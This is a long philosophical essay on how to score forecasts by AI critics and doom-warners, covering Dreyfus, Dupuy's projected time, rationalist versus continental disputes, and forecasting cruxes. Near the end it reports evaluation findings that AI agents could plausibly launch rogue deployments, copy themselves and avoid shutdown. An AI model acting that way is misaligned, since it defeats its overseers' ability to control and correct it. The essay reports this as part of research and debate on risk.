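| Those tasks may need a machine whose single parts have no easily described function | Untested | Largely right |
| Such a machine will not be a digital computer | Untested | Wrong |
| A chess player who can call on a machine to calculate will be formidable | Untested | Right, though programs no longer need the human |

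The fourth row comes from a suggestion by the engineer Claude Shannon, which Dreyfus quoted with approval. Shannon imagined a computer that worked naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". This is a good description of a neural network, in which knowledge is spread over billions of numbers that mean little individually. But neural networks run on digital computers. Dreyfus recognised that a digital computer could in principle simulate a brain by solving the equations for its chemistry, but he dismissed the idea because the calculation would take too long. He did not foresee a program that copies only the brain's rough organisation and learns the rest from examples.

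The paper's table also lists proofs in the harder parts of mathematics among the tasks that need intuition. Armstrong and colleagues made a related distinction between achievements that take "grind" and those that take insight. They showed how hard it is to predict when the second kind will happen with the example of the Riemann hypothesis, which AI helped to prove in November 2026.

Dreyfus's later remarks about bodies have not proved much more accurate. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968), an AI researcher at MIT, mocked him for doubting that a computer could move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. In 2024, a robot arm from Google DeepMind won 13 of 29 ping-pong matches against human players.

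The other side's record from that period is no better. Dreyfus opened his paper with Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Simon was off by three decades. Dreyfus hoped that AI researchers would meet in November 1967 to compare this and Simon's other predictions with reality.

### What the translation kept and lost

A grader who restates an interpretation as predictions can easily change its meaning. In *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, Martin and Williams (2025) trace how journalists turned Dreyfus's account of a past event into a universal prediction. Dreyfus had written that one program lost to a ten-year-old at chess in October 1960, and the press reported him as saying that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old.

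Dreyfus's own summary was also a little generous. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, he said on television that he had always accepted that computers could in principle play world-champion chess. Martin and Williams find that this follows from his paper. But in the same paper he also lists chess among "uncomputable games" and predicts that the limits of a chess program guided by rules of thumb will become "a matter of principle rather than simply of practice".

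Martin and Williams call his reasoning "argument-by-diagnosis". He observed a pattern of success and failure, then explained it with one claim about computers and another about people. The grading includes the claim about computers but mostly leaves out the claim about people, which is that experts do not reach their judgements by following rules. No victory by a machine could refute that claim.

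This also helps to explain why his forecast failed. Dreyfus assumed that programmers would have to turn an expert's skill into explicit rules, and he was right that this would go badly. But Deep Blue stored 700,000 grandmaster games and favoured moves that had worked in them, so it could use the players' skill without anybody stating it as a rule. Language models do something similar with human writing. AlphaZero instead learned by playing against itself. Dreyfus's arguments gave good reason to doubt the methods of 1965 but much less reason to doubt digital computers in general.

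The graders also left out part of his conclusion. Their quotation goes straight from "nothing directly" to the long-run need for non-digital machines, omitting his advice that in the short run people should work on cooperation between humans and computers. That was among his best suggestions, and he looks more like a naysayer without it.

Dreyfus's admirers can give him too much credit. Components' *Building Heideggerian AI* claims that neural networks vindicated him and "falsified rationalism", the view that minds work by arranging logical representations of the world. The networks' success shows that a machine can learn to recognise a strawberry without a list of rules, but it doesn't show how people recognise one. The essay also treats present-day rationalist bloggers as heirs of Descartes, although Yudkowsky and Soares fear AI partly because engineers train it instead of writing its rules.

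Shakeri takes a third approach, conceding that Dreyfus turned out to be partly wrong about the engineering, but asking what a machine is doing when it performs a task instead of whether it can perform it. A model can assign a 60 percent probability to one reading of a sentence and 40 percent to another, but Shakeri argues that it cannot recognise when a situation calls for commitment instead of a probability. Critics are entitled to ask a new question, but Dreyfus's successes were about what machines could do, so they don't support a claim that machines could do everything and still lack something.

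Searle's Chinese Room shows the limit of scoring an argument as a prediction. Searle said explicitly that his argument didn't restrict how well a machine might perform. Armstrong and colleagues still drew three predictions from the intuitions around it, including that a project using brain-like parts would be more likely to succeed than one using ordinary programming. In 2014 they thought it was too early to judge. Language models running on ordinary chips now count against that prediction, unless a simulated neural network is brain-like enough. Searle could accept either result without changing his mind about understanding.

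### Hui's myth

Hui wrote in June 2023 that the singularity "remains a myth", and a harmful one when people present it as the near future. The singularity usually means a point at which machines improve themselves so fast that people can no longer follow or control what happens. In the scheme used for Dreyfus, Hui's statement is a general claim about the field, based on a philosophical argument. The obvious prediction to extract from it is that no singularity will happen soon.

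No singularity has happened by December 2026, but that earns Hui very little credit, much as human survival to 2100 would barely favour the lower estimates of extinction risk. Even someone who believed in 2023 that a singularity was near might have given it only a 5 percent chance of arriving by now. Hui also gave no date for "near", and his sentence begins with "so far".

Hui's reason is more useful for a test. He thinks that machines can approach a singularity only by "dealing with content", and that ChatGPT's kind of reflection is purely formal. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis might not count as dealing with content, since mathematics is itself highly formal. Better candidates would be a model that reads a laboratory's results and proposes an experiment that works, or AI that speeds up AI research, which *AI 2027* says is already happening. Hui has not said whether either of these would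 count, and until he does, nobody can tell whether events since 2023 support him.

The extracted prediction also leaves out the word "harmful". Whether or not a singularity is coming, talk of one might distract people from the badly paid workers who check AI's answers, and a grader would need different evidence to judge that. The essay's plainest forecast, which a tournament could test directly, comes in its last sentence, where Hui calls it highly probable that the industry's prophets will find that machines predict the future better than they do.

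### Jonas and the merit of being wrong

Hui accuses the technology industry of making prophecies that help to fulfil themselves. A warning is meant to help prevent what it predicts, so its accuracy is hard to judge from what happens afterwards.

Hans Jonas, another former student of Heidegger, gave the best-known defence of such warnings in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued that people recognise an evil more readily than a good, and often learn what they value only by imagining its loss. Healthy people, for example, seldom think about their health. He therefore thought that anyone deciding about a powerful technology should imagine its worst distant effects and let themselves be moved by them, a method he called the *heuristics of fear*. He also argued that when humanity's existence is at stake, the gloomy forecast should count for more than the hopeful one.

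Imagining a danger can help people find out what to protect, but it doesn't show how likely the danger is. Fear can also support opposite conclusions. A reader who vividly imagines the other disasters that Bostrom hoped superintelligence could prevent might conclude that people should hurry to build it.

In *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, Dupuy (2020), a French philosopher at Stanford, quotes Jonas's remark that a prophecy of doom is made to prevent its own fulfilment. Jonas thought it would be the height of injustice to mock the prophets afterwards because the worst did not happen, since their warning may have prevented it. In an early case from the Bible, Jonah announced that Nineveh would fall in forty days, but the people repented and God spared the city, which made Jonah furious.

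### Dupuy's fixed future

In *How to Think About Catastrophe*, Dupuy (2022) tries to explain why such warnings so often fail. His view, which he calls *enlightened doomsaying*, is that people may know a catastrophe is coming and still not believe it. They imagine time as a tree in which some branches avoid the disaster, so it is easy to assume they are on a safe one. He proposes that they treat the catastrophe as a fixed part of the future and look back from it to ask what they should have done.

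Jean-Pierre Dupuy calls this way of thinking *projected time*. It has roots in an ancient puzzle about three beliefs that his Stanford profile page lists as incompatible: the past is fixed, the possible cannot lead to the impossible, and the future is open. In projected time, Dupuy gives up the third, so whatever doesn't happen was never possible.

If people hear a forecast of this kind of future and react to it, their reaction must bring about the future that was forecast. Such a forecast is a *fixed point*, the mathematical term for a value that a process returns unchanged.

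Suppose a river flood would ruin 120 houses in a town if nobody expected it, and residents protect one house for every two in the official forecast. A forecast of 120 leads them to protect 60, so only 60 are ruined and the forecast is wrong. A forecast of 80 leads them to protect 40, so 80 are ruined and the forecast is right. This is the fixed point, the only forecast that remains true after people hear it.

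Now suppose the river will destroy either the whole town or nothing. If the forecaster announces destruction, the residents raise the bank and the town survives, but if the forecaster announces safety, they do nothing and the river destroys the town. Neither announcement is a fixed point, because each leads the residents to act in a way that makes it false, which is the problem Jonah faced.

A forecaster whose warning changes the outcome can still make a true prediction by announcing a probability. Suppose the chance of destruction is 90 percent if the forecaster announces no risk, and falls by 8 percentage points for every 10 points of announced risk, because people work harder on the bank. Announcing 50 percent lowers the chance by 40 points, to 50 percent, so the announcement is true. In 1954, Herbert Simon, whose AI predictions Dreyfus later mocked, proved similarly that a published election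 forecast can be correct even though voters react to it, provided that small changes in the forecast produce only small changes in the vote.

But a less accurate warning can protect more towns. If a forecaster gives each of 100 such towns a 50 percent chance of destruction, about 50 will be destroyed. If the forecaster instead tells each town that its destruction is certain, about 10 will be destroyed and the other 90 will have had false alarms. The 50 percent forecast has a much better squared error, 0.25 against 0.90, but the forecast of certain destruction saves about 40 more towns. This advantage probably won't last, since residents who notice the false alarms will work less on the bank.

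Dupuy denies that the two futures are alternatives, so his own solution does not use probabilities. The Philosophical Salon quotes his account of nuclear deterrence, in which the fixed future contains both the war and its absence, in a "superposition of states". The threat would frighten no one if that future did not contain the war, but if it contained only the war, the two sides would be bound to destroy each other.

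### Objections to projected time

The most obvious objection is that this makes no sense. Inference's *mad made world* discusses a parable by the philosopher Günther Anders in which Noah mourns the victims of the flood before they have died. His mourning leads someone to offer help with an ark, "so that this may become false". The essay calls the appeal moving but asks how anyone can avoid something that will always have been inevitable. Calling this superposition, a term borrowed from physics, does not really solve the problem. Under Dupuy's own rule, a war that will not happen was never possible, and it is hard to see why an impossible war should frighten anybody.

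There is also the practical objection that people who believe disaster is certain may give up. Dupuy needs them to believe in it strongly enough to act, while still believing that action can help.

A case for urgency can also rest on an open future. *an introduction to neo fatalism*, a post on LessWrong, describes an urn that starts with one red ball and one blue. You repeatedly draw a ball and put it back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls eventually settles, but at the start it could end up anywhere between none and all. The first draw moves the expected share to either a third or two thirds. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, the colour of the next one makes a difference of about a thousandth. If technology develops like this, people have good reason to act early, even though no outcome was inevitable at the start.

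This still leaves open how to score a warning afterwards. *Reasoning the Disaster* (Simmons, 2016) quotes Dupuy as saying that a catastrophe that does not occur remains a possibility, because it will always be true that it could have happened. That seems to conflict with projected time, and it is too generous as a scoring rule, because someone who predicted a comet strike without good grounds could use the same defence when no comet arrived.

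When people act on a warning and the harm does not occur, evidence can sometimes show whether the danger was real. In 1974, chemists warned that gases in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed to restrict them in 1987, and the worst did not happen. By then, scientists had measured a hole over Antarctica and understood the chemical reactions, so they could calculate what would have followed without the treaty. The warnings about computers failing on 1 January 2000 are harder to score. Companies and governments spent enormous sums on repairs and little went wrong, but little also went wrong in some countries that had prepared much less.

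### The same problem in AI risk

If governments adopt the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want and people survive, critics can say that the doom never came, and the two authors can say that the ban worked. Their title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, allows for this because it is a scenario in Armstrong's sense, and the prediction remains unscored if nobody builds it. *AI 2027* protects its dates in much the same way, by making an exception for a deliberate slowdown.

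Such conditions are legitimate, but they exclude the futures in which the warning worked. The example of the towns also suggests that a writer who thinks the risk is 50 percent may be tempted to announce 95 percent because that might save more lives, and readers can't easily tell this from sincere alarm. Rationalist writers place a high value on stating credences honestly, so many would consider such exaggeration a serious fault. Jonas could have defended giving the worst case more weight in a decision, but that is different from misreporting its probability.

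A warning can also make the danger worse. In 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in human-level AI and had played a critical part in the decision to start the company. If that is right, warning of the risk may sometimes have raised it. Anyone scoring such a warning has to know whether people's reactions raised or lowered the risk, as well as what the warning said.

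### Tests a critic could accept

Critics are most useful when they name in advance what would surprise them. Dreyfus came close, because his table listed particular tasks. If he had also marked the task he would be most surprised to see a digital computer do by 1985, readers would have learned how much of his theory depended on computers failing at it.

Shakeri could say now what would count as evidence against the claim that AI systems cannot question their own goals. Suppose engineers train a model only to raise a hospital's efficiency score, and it objects that some patients should not be ranked. If that would surprise Shakeri, the diagnosis is open to evidence. If Shakeri would call the objection just more calculation, nobody should use the diagnosis to decide which jobs to give machines.

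Critics should also approve the translation before anyone grades it. Searle would presumably have struck out the prediction about brain-like parts, and Dreyfus would have restored the advice about cooperation. Graders could then check whether the approved predictions beat the simple trend rule that outperformed individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament. A diagnosis that does no better might still help readers notice what they had taken for granted, and a later reader can judge whether it does without waiting for a prediction to come due.

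People who issue a warning can forecast what will happen if others ignore it and what will happen if they act on it, and can name the signs they expect to see before it is too late. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, could predict, for each of the next three years, how often models in controlled tests will pursue goals that nobody gave them. Researchers could check those figures even if a ban later made the main prediction impossible to score.

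## Why each side sees no argument in the other's work

Rationalists and continental critics can agree on a test only if each side thinks the other has said something worth testing. Many on both sides don't think so, because each group rejects texts that break a certain rule, and much of the other group's best-known work breaks it.

### Beliefs that pay rent

*Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)* begins with two people arguing about whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. One uses "sound" to mean vibrations in the air, and the other uses it to mean hearing. Both would expect the same recording from a recorder left beside the tree, so they disagree only about the word. Yudkowsky's rule that a belief should lead to specific expectations exposes such disputes, and he adds that asking what a belief rules out is even better.

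The rule allows beliefs about things nobody can see. To predict when a bowling ball dropped from a tall building will land, you need beliefs about gravity and the building's height. If the building is 120 metres tall, you can expect the crash about five seconds later. A belief breaks the rule when it leads only to other beliefs. Yudkowsky calls such beliefs "floating" and tells readers to evict them.

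Yudkowsky's example of an empty label was "post-utopian", applied to an invented novelist, Wulky Wilkinsen, but a commenter answered that readers can infer quite a lot from it. Utopian fiction presents a much better society as achievable, and post-utopian fiction reacts against it, so readers should more often find flawed characters who stay flawed and idealistic projects that fail in post-utopian fiction. The commenter offered H. G. Wells's *A Modern Utopia* as an example of utopian fiction and Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as an example of post-utopian fiction. Others objected that Huxley's novel is simply dystopian, or asked where Ursula Le Guin's *The Dispossessed* belongs. They could use events in the novels to argue about this, which would be impossible if readers could predict nothing from the label. Another commenter, who had never heard the term, guessed that Wilkinsen came 5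 to 15 years after a group of admired utopian writers.

The current version of the essay calls Wilkinsen "retropositional" instead. This is a better example of an empty word, but it no longer counts against literary scholars, because none of them use it. To show that a real critical term is empty, you would have to ask someone who uses it what they would be surprised to find in the book.

Yudkowsky's rule is also a problem for Carlsmith's sixth premise, that permanent human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave this a probability of 95 percent, but someone who gave it 5 percent, perhaps because they would welcome AI successors, could expect the same events. Yudkowsky can reply that his rule is for factual questions and that this one is partly about values, but then he can't use the rule to dismiss a continental critic's value judgements either.

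### Calculation and meditation

Heidegger set out a very different rule in October 1955, in a speech honouring a composer from his home town. He said that people think calculatively when they take conditions as given and work out how to achieve some purpose, with or without numbers, and meditatively when they ask what the whole activity means. He considered both kinds of thinking necessary, but thought people were so busy calculating that they had stopped thinking meditatively.

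Heidegger quoted a statement by eighteen Nobel Prize winners that science is a road to a happier life, and denied that any reflection lay behind it. The line is the one optimistic sentence in the Mainau Declaration of July 1955, an early warning about human extinction, which goes on to say that science is giving humanity the means to destroy itself. He wanted the scientists to ask what had allowed modern technology to release atomic energy at all. As for the danger that this energy might run out of control and destroy everything, he simply said that people would succeed in taming it.

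Heidegger expected listeners to object that meditative thinking floats above reality, which is close to Yudkowsky's own wording. He answered that such thinking takes practice and the patience of a farmer waiting for seed to ripen. A farmer knows by autumn whether the seed was good, but Heidegger names nothing that would show a meditation had failed.

*Traditional and Critical Theory* (Horkheimer 2002) gives a version of the rule that is easier to apply. Max Horkheimer wrote the essay in 1937, while running the Frankfurt School's institute in exile. He describes traditional theory as a set of linked propositions that scholars check against facts. Such a theory is often conditional: given circumstances *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the theorist expects *q*, but without *d*, the theorist expects *r*. Carlsmith's premises and the *AI 2027* simulation are traditional theories in this sense.

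Horkheimer objects that traditional theorists treat the facts and purposes of their research as coming from outside it. In his view, society has shaped the facts by producing much of what people look at and by forming the way they look. A critical theorist is therefore suspicious of words such as "useful" and "productive" as the existing order understands them. For example, a traditional theorist asks how fast METR's time horizon is growing, while Horkheimer might have asked why people measure a machine's progress by the hours of skilled labour it can replace.

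He knew that specialists would hear such questions as "half conceptual poetry, half impotent expression of states of mind". He still wanted traditional theory developed as fully as possible, because every society has to cope with nature. Neither he nor Heidegger thought calculation was worthless, but a reader trained on them may finish Carlsmith's report and feel that the important thinking has not begun.

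### What "existential" means

In *Calamity Theory* (2021), Schuster and Woods, who both teach English literature, apply this rule to research on existential risk. They begin their third chapter, *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, by complaining that they have never seen anyone in the field discuss what "existential" means. They reject the split between analytic and continental philosophy as an excuse, since the field describes itself as interdisciplinary. For existentialists such as Kierkegaard and Beauvoir, to exist is to be mortal and to have to make sense of life without guarantees. Bostrom hopes that people will eventually overcome much of this frailty, so Schuster and Woods conclude that he sees remaining existential, in this sense, as the greatest existential risk.

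Taken literally, their complaint is wrong. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* defined the term in 2002 as threats that could cause human extinction or destroy the potential of intelligent life from Earth. Within months of *Calamity Theory*, Cremer and Kemp, who worked at the field's own institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, criticised such definitions in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They wanted to study how humanity might die out separately from the question of which societies are good, because a definition based on lost value ties the field to one group's values. Greaves has since devoted a paper, *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, to comparing definitions.

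Schuster and Woods's real objection is that Bostrom ignores existentialism, and they need a reason why he shouldn't. The shared word "existential" is not enough of a reason. Engineers define "stress" as force per unit of area without discussing anxiety, and their work doesn't suffer from the omission.

A better reason is that Bostrom's definition can count even a peaceful world as an existential catastrophe if it stops developing new technology. Schuster and Woods might be satisfied with that future, so they and Bostrom could expect the same events but give very different probabilities of existential catastrophe. By Yudkowsky's rule, they would be arguing about a word, like two people who disagree about whether a tree falling in an empty forest makes a sound.

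Schuster and Woods, referring back to their second chapter, "Probability and Speculation", also say that the field rests on an "undertheorized difference between unlikely and impossible". The difference matters when the stakes are enormous. If a catastrophe would wipe out ten quadrillion future lives, a one-in-a-billion chance of it means an expected loss of ten million. If it is impossible, the expected loss is zero. No one could use a record of past events to tell those two cases apart, so a writer needs further argument to get from "nobody has proved it impossible" to a small positive probability.

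*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a post on a rationalist forum, turns a suspicion of given categories like Horkheimer's into a claim that a mathematician could check. One way to choose starting probabilities is to favour simpler hypotheses, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes each one. That length depends on the programming language, and the post compares conceptual frameworks to such languages. Suppose describing a safe future takes ten more binary digits than describing doom in one language, and ten fewer in another. Each extra digit halves the probability, so the starting odds change from 1,024 to 1 in favour of doom to 1,024 to 1 against it. Plenty of evidence would eventually outweigh the difference, but an unprecedented catastrophe provides very little. The post argues that averaging over many models doesn't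 help if a change of framework reverses which futures look simple.

### Quirky or offensive

Some outsiders judge the people rather than their claims or vocabulary. In a review of Tom Chivers's *The AI Does Not Hate You*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2019) praised Chivers, a British journalist, for assessing rationalist ideas "on a scale from true to false, rather than from quirky to offensive". Aaronson knew of almost no other outsider who had done so. He also liked that Chivers wanted to be able to repeat an argument correctly before attacking it.

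This is a fair complaint about critics who stop once they have shown that rationalists are odd. But a commenter turned it against Aaronson, who had given four reasons for growing closer to the community. Two were Scott Alexander's writing and an online quarrel that had shown him who his friends were. The other two, progress in machine learning and some interesting research papers, concerned AI, but he still did not know whether AI would threaten civilisation even within 500 years. The commenter expected something more substantial from someone joining an intellectual movement.

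### Missing warrants and different questions

In Toulmin's terms, readers who say a text contains no argument may have found the claim and the grounds but not the warrant that connects them. Writers tend to leave out warrants that their usual readers accept. Schuster and Woods don't explain why a field should answer to a tradition with which it shares a word, and rationalists seldom explain why a careful thinker should have a probability for almost everything. An outsider can ask for the missing warrant and then judge it. But missing warrants can't be the whole explanation, because a Heideggerian may still say that Carlsmith has not begun to think, even after understanding exactly why he multiplies six numbers.

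The two sides are often answering different questions, but this does not fully explain why each accuses the other of failing to argue. The Nobel laureates wanted to prevent annihilation, and Heidegger wanted to know what had made it possible. An answer to one question need not contradict an answer to the other, and people who realise they are asking different questions have no reason to make that accusation. The questions also sometimes overlap. Heidegger ranked dangers, as Bostrom does, when he said in the same speech that a far greater danger than nuclear war would arise once the threat of war had gone, because people might come to accept calculation as the only kind of thinking.

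### A claim or a vocabulary

The two sides also differ in what they assess. Yudkowsky tests beliefs one at a time or in small groups, such as beliefs about gravity and the height of a building. Horkheimer says that the concepts of critical theory become clear only within the whole theory, and that anyone who takes them out of it will find contradictions. "Entrepreneur", for example, means a competing manufacturer in the nineteenth-century version of the theory and a monopolist in the twentieth-century one. A rationalist who looks for a prediction in a single sentence of critical theory may therefore find none. Given a table of conditional probabilities, a critic may see only a vocabulary that nobody has questioned.

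This explains the quarrel over "existential" better than the other accounts. Schuster and Woods could accept every factual claim in Bostrom's paper and still object to what he counts as an existential catastrophe. People can compare what two vocabularies group together and ask whether any decision depends on the difference, even though neither vocabulary is true or false. Cremer and Kemp's proposal invites that comparison.

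Horkheimer makes his own vocabulary much harder to assess. He writes that there are "no general criteria" for judging critical theory as a whole, and that winning over a majority would not show it was right. If its parts can't be judged separately either, no criticism can count against it. But readers can check some of his claims separately, such as his claim that managers had taken control of large companies from their legal owners. The American scholars Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means had published figures on this in 1932, and a reader could consult those figures without accepting anything else in the essay.

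### Deep disagreement

In the 1985 paper that introduced the idea of deep disagreement, Fogelin argued that when people lack shared beliefs and shared ways of settling disputes, they can keep disagreeing even after both sides have corrected their mistakes and agreed on the facts. One of his examples was preferential treatment for groups that have suffered discrimination, where opponents may deny that a group, as distinct from its members, can have a moral claim. Fogelin thought people might be persuaded in such cases, but not by arguments.

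Many people accept something from both sides, which suggests that the dispute between rationalists and continental critics is not this deep throughout. Heidegger called calculation indispensable. Schuster and Woods criticise the reliance on statistical models but think people should be able to use calculative reason to assess existential risks. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* describes how Moynihan moved from English to history and found hundreds of books about the apocalypse but none about the history of human extinction as an idea. He wrote one, and the podcast presents it as a contribution to understanding existential risk.

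One disagreement in *Calamity Theory*, over whether people should try to escape frailty and death, does look deep. Schuster and Woods draw on Jonas to argue that we owe later generations a habitable world and the capacity to have duties, but not perfection. Bostrom thinks that remaining as we are could waste most of what the future might hold. No experiment would settle this. But Ray Brassier, a philosopher who draws on Marxism and continental theory as well as analytic philosophy, largely takes Bostrom's side. Schuster and Woods report that he asks what is reasonable about accepting birth, suffering and death as unavoidable. The book's deepest disagreement therefore divides continental philosophers from one another, so it can't explain why one tradition fails to see arguments in the other.

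### The differend

In *The Differend* (1983), the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard described a more unequal conflict than Fogelin's stalemate. A differend is a dispute in which no single rule of judgement suits both parties, so applying one party's rule wrongs the other. In Lyotard's example, a worker can complain to a labour tribunal about wages or hours. But if she objects that her work is not a commodity at all, the tribunal can't hear her complaint and the employer wins, because the law the tribunal applies already treats her work as something she sells.

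Some disputes about AI probably fit this description. A novelist can sue an AI company for damages for copying her books. But if she objects to anyone treating a novel as a stock of training material, which is roughly Heidegger's complaint about the Rhine, a court may have no way to consider her objection.

The quarrel over "existential" fits this explanation less well, since Cremer and Kemp made a closely related criticism in language that the field uses. The rationalist can also go unheard. Horkheimer says that ideology may limit and corrupt the consciousness of every social class, so a defender of his theory can treat any doubt about it as another symptom of ideology. In a seminar where everyone accepts this, participants may treat a request for evidence as a failure to understand.

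### When the charge is correct

Schuster and Woods reject mass surveillance as a protection against existential risk, partly because they can't imagine it stopping every malicious person. They suggest the only real way to reduce the risk may be to convince everyone to share the planet, but they offer almost no argument for this. Their objection to surveillance applies here too, because one unconvinced person with an engineered virus might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Sharing the planet also would not prevent an asteroid impact.

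Horkheimer writes that under monopoly capitalism the individual "no longer has any ideas of his own". He was a refugee from Nazi Germany, which makes the exaggeration understandable, but he gives no evidence for the claim. It also seems to conflict with his statement that truth survives among small groups of admirable people, who presumably have ideas of their own.

In his 1955 speech, Heidegger said that no group of statesmen, scientists or business leaders could brake or direct the progress of history in the atomic age. If he was right, a treaty to halt AI would seem hopeless. He reasoned that people cannot control the forces of technology because they did not make them, but he gave no support for this. Eight years later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Heidegger could answer that the treaty did not change the way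 of seeing that underlies technology. That may be true, but then his speech gives no reason to think that an AI treaty would fail.

Rationalists also sometimes offer no argument. A person who announces a p(doom) of 30 percent without giving reasons has only reported a state of mind. Horkheimer expected specialists to say this, among other things, about his own work. A continental critic would also be right that Carlsmith's report contains hardly any argument for its sixth premise, the one that depends most on what makes a human future valuable.

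## Candidates for a shared standard of evidence

Two people can agree that a claim needs more support and still disagree about what would count as support. Researchers have tried several procedures that might help, though few of them designed these for disputes between rationalists and continental critics. A procedure should be called shared only if people on either side could use it and discover that they were wrong.

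### Numbered premises

One procedure is to write out an opponent's argument as numbered premises and check each one. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) does this for three objections that circulate mainly in interviews, opinion pieces and blogs. One of its seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, so readers have some reason to check that the paper states the objections fairly.

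The first objection, the Distraction Argument, has two premises. One is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation, helps companies steer public debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate on future AI. The other is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts people from the harms AI does today. Together the premises entail that the talk does distract people from those harms, so anyone who denies this has to reject at least one premise.

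Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each supposed effect of talk about catastrophic AI risk exists, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. Politicians do not seem distracted, since California's governor signed bills on deepfakes in September 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk later that month. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction objection is largely unsupported, though they allow that the talk might cause some distraction.

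Because the premises are stated explicitly, a critic can also see what is wrong with them. The first premise joins its four effects with "and", so disproving any one of them makes it false, even though a single real effect might be enough to distract people. Swoboda and colleagues say they care less about what particular writers meant than about stating arguments clearly. This can lead to mistakes, such as their report that Carlsmith does not define existential risk and is concerned with extinction. His sixth premise relies on a definition in terms of lost value.

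The second objection they consider is that AI endangers humanity only through human failings such as recklessness and malice, so an AI takeover needs little separate study. They point out that the premise becomes trivially true if its defender finds a human failing behind every counterexample. The third objection is that people would have several chances to stop a dangerous AI, for instance by switching it off. Their answer comes close to the same fault, because they argue that a superintelligence is by definition better than people at planning and persuasion, and so would have prepared for this.

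In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) automated the procedure and applied it to what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview series about science and technology, said about the effects of AI between 2018 and 2026. Language models extracted 1,943 conclusions with their premises, and labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a definition, a causal belief or a value judgement. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their answers and decided. For 76 percent of the conclusions, the models also had to supply premises that the argument needed but the speaker had not stated. Speakers left about 43 percent of their value judgements unstated, but only 9 percent of their facts.

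The researchers then paired optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, 82 percent of 9,182 pairs reached contradictory conclusions. For each contradiction, the researchers used the models to identify its roots, meaning disagreements that would remain even if the pair settled their other disagreements. About 40 percent of the roots concerned causal beliefs, 26 percent forecasts, 19 percent present facts, and 11 percent values. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

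Values seemed to matter more in the debate about AI companions, although the sample was too small to be sure. The entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda argued that chatbots can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute her measurements, but he doubted that comfort from an artificial partner was the good she was trying to measure.

Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. The larger problem is that the method detects a disagreement only when two speakers make incompatible claims about the same thing. A Heideggerian who objects to describing the future as a set of risks contradicts nobody's premise, so the method would hardly register the objection. Koçak and colleagues expect the complaint that their method misses hidden values, and answer that the models recover unstated premises. But the models can recover only the premises that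 somebody's argument needs, so they can't recover a question that no guest raised.

Critics who accept this standard have to state their claims one at a time, which Horkheimer thought would make a critical theory look contradictory. Rationalists can no longer use a parable or a link to support a step in an argument, and they have to write down the value judgements they usually leave out. Each side should also let the other correct its list of premises before anyone marks the premises.

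### Questions that would change minds

Two people can know which premise they dispute and still not know how to settle it. After the 2022 tournament, where months of argument had changed few minds, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a smaller and more intensive version, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people seriously worried about AI. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read each other's arguments, debated online and summarised each other's views in video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the typical worried participant spent 31.

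The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, but three of the six people who lowered their figures said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously. The organisers found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed.

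The participants also searched for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their beliefs about 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250. A good crux needs an answer that is both informative and reasonably likely. In one of the report's illustrations, a person who gives catastrophe a 25 percent chance gives a certain result a 20 percent chance. The result would lower their credence in catastrophe to 6.2 percent, and its absence would raise it to 29.7 percent. Weighted by their chances, the two figures must average 25 percent, because otherwise the person should already have changed their mind.

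One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) provides some relevant evidence from tests of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside such companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, in which a set of agents runs without people knowing. The sceptics had said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would impress them more than theory. But they could reasonably ask whether a minimal deployment meets the description in the crux, since starting an extra copy on a company's own servers is much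 easier than breaking into somebody else's.

People who agree on an indicator can still disagree about what it would show. The organisers asked participants what would follow if the world economy grew by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2070. Ten thought catastrophe would be more likely, eight thought it would be less likely, and four saw no effect. Some reasoned that such growth would require very powerful AI, and others that it would show people had learned to control AI.

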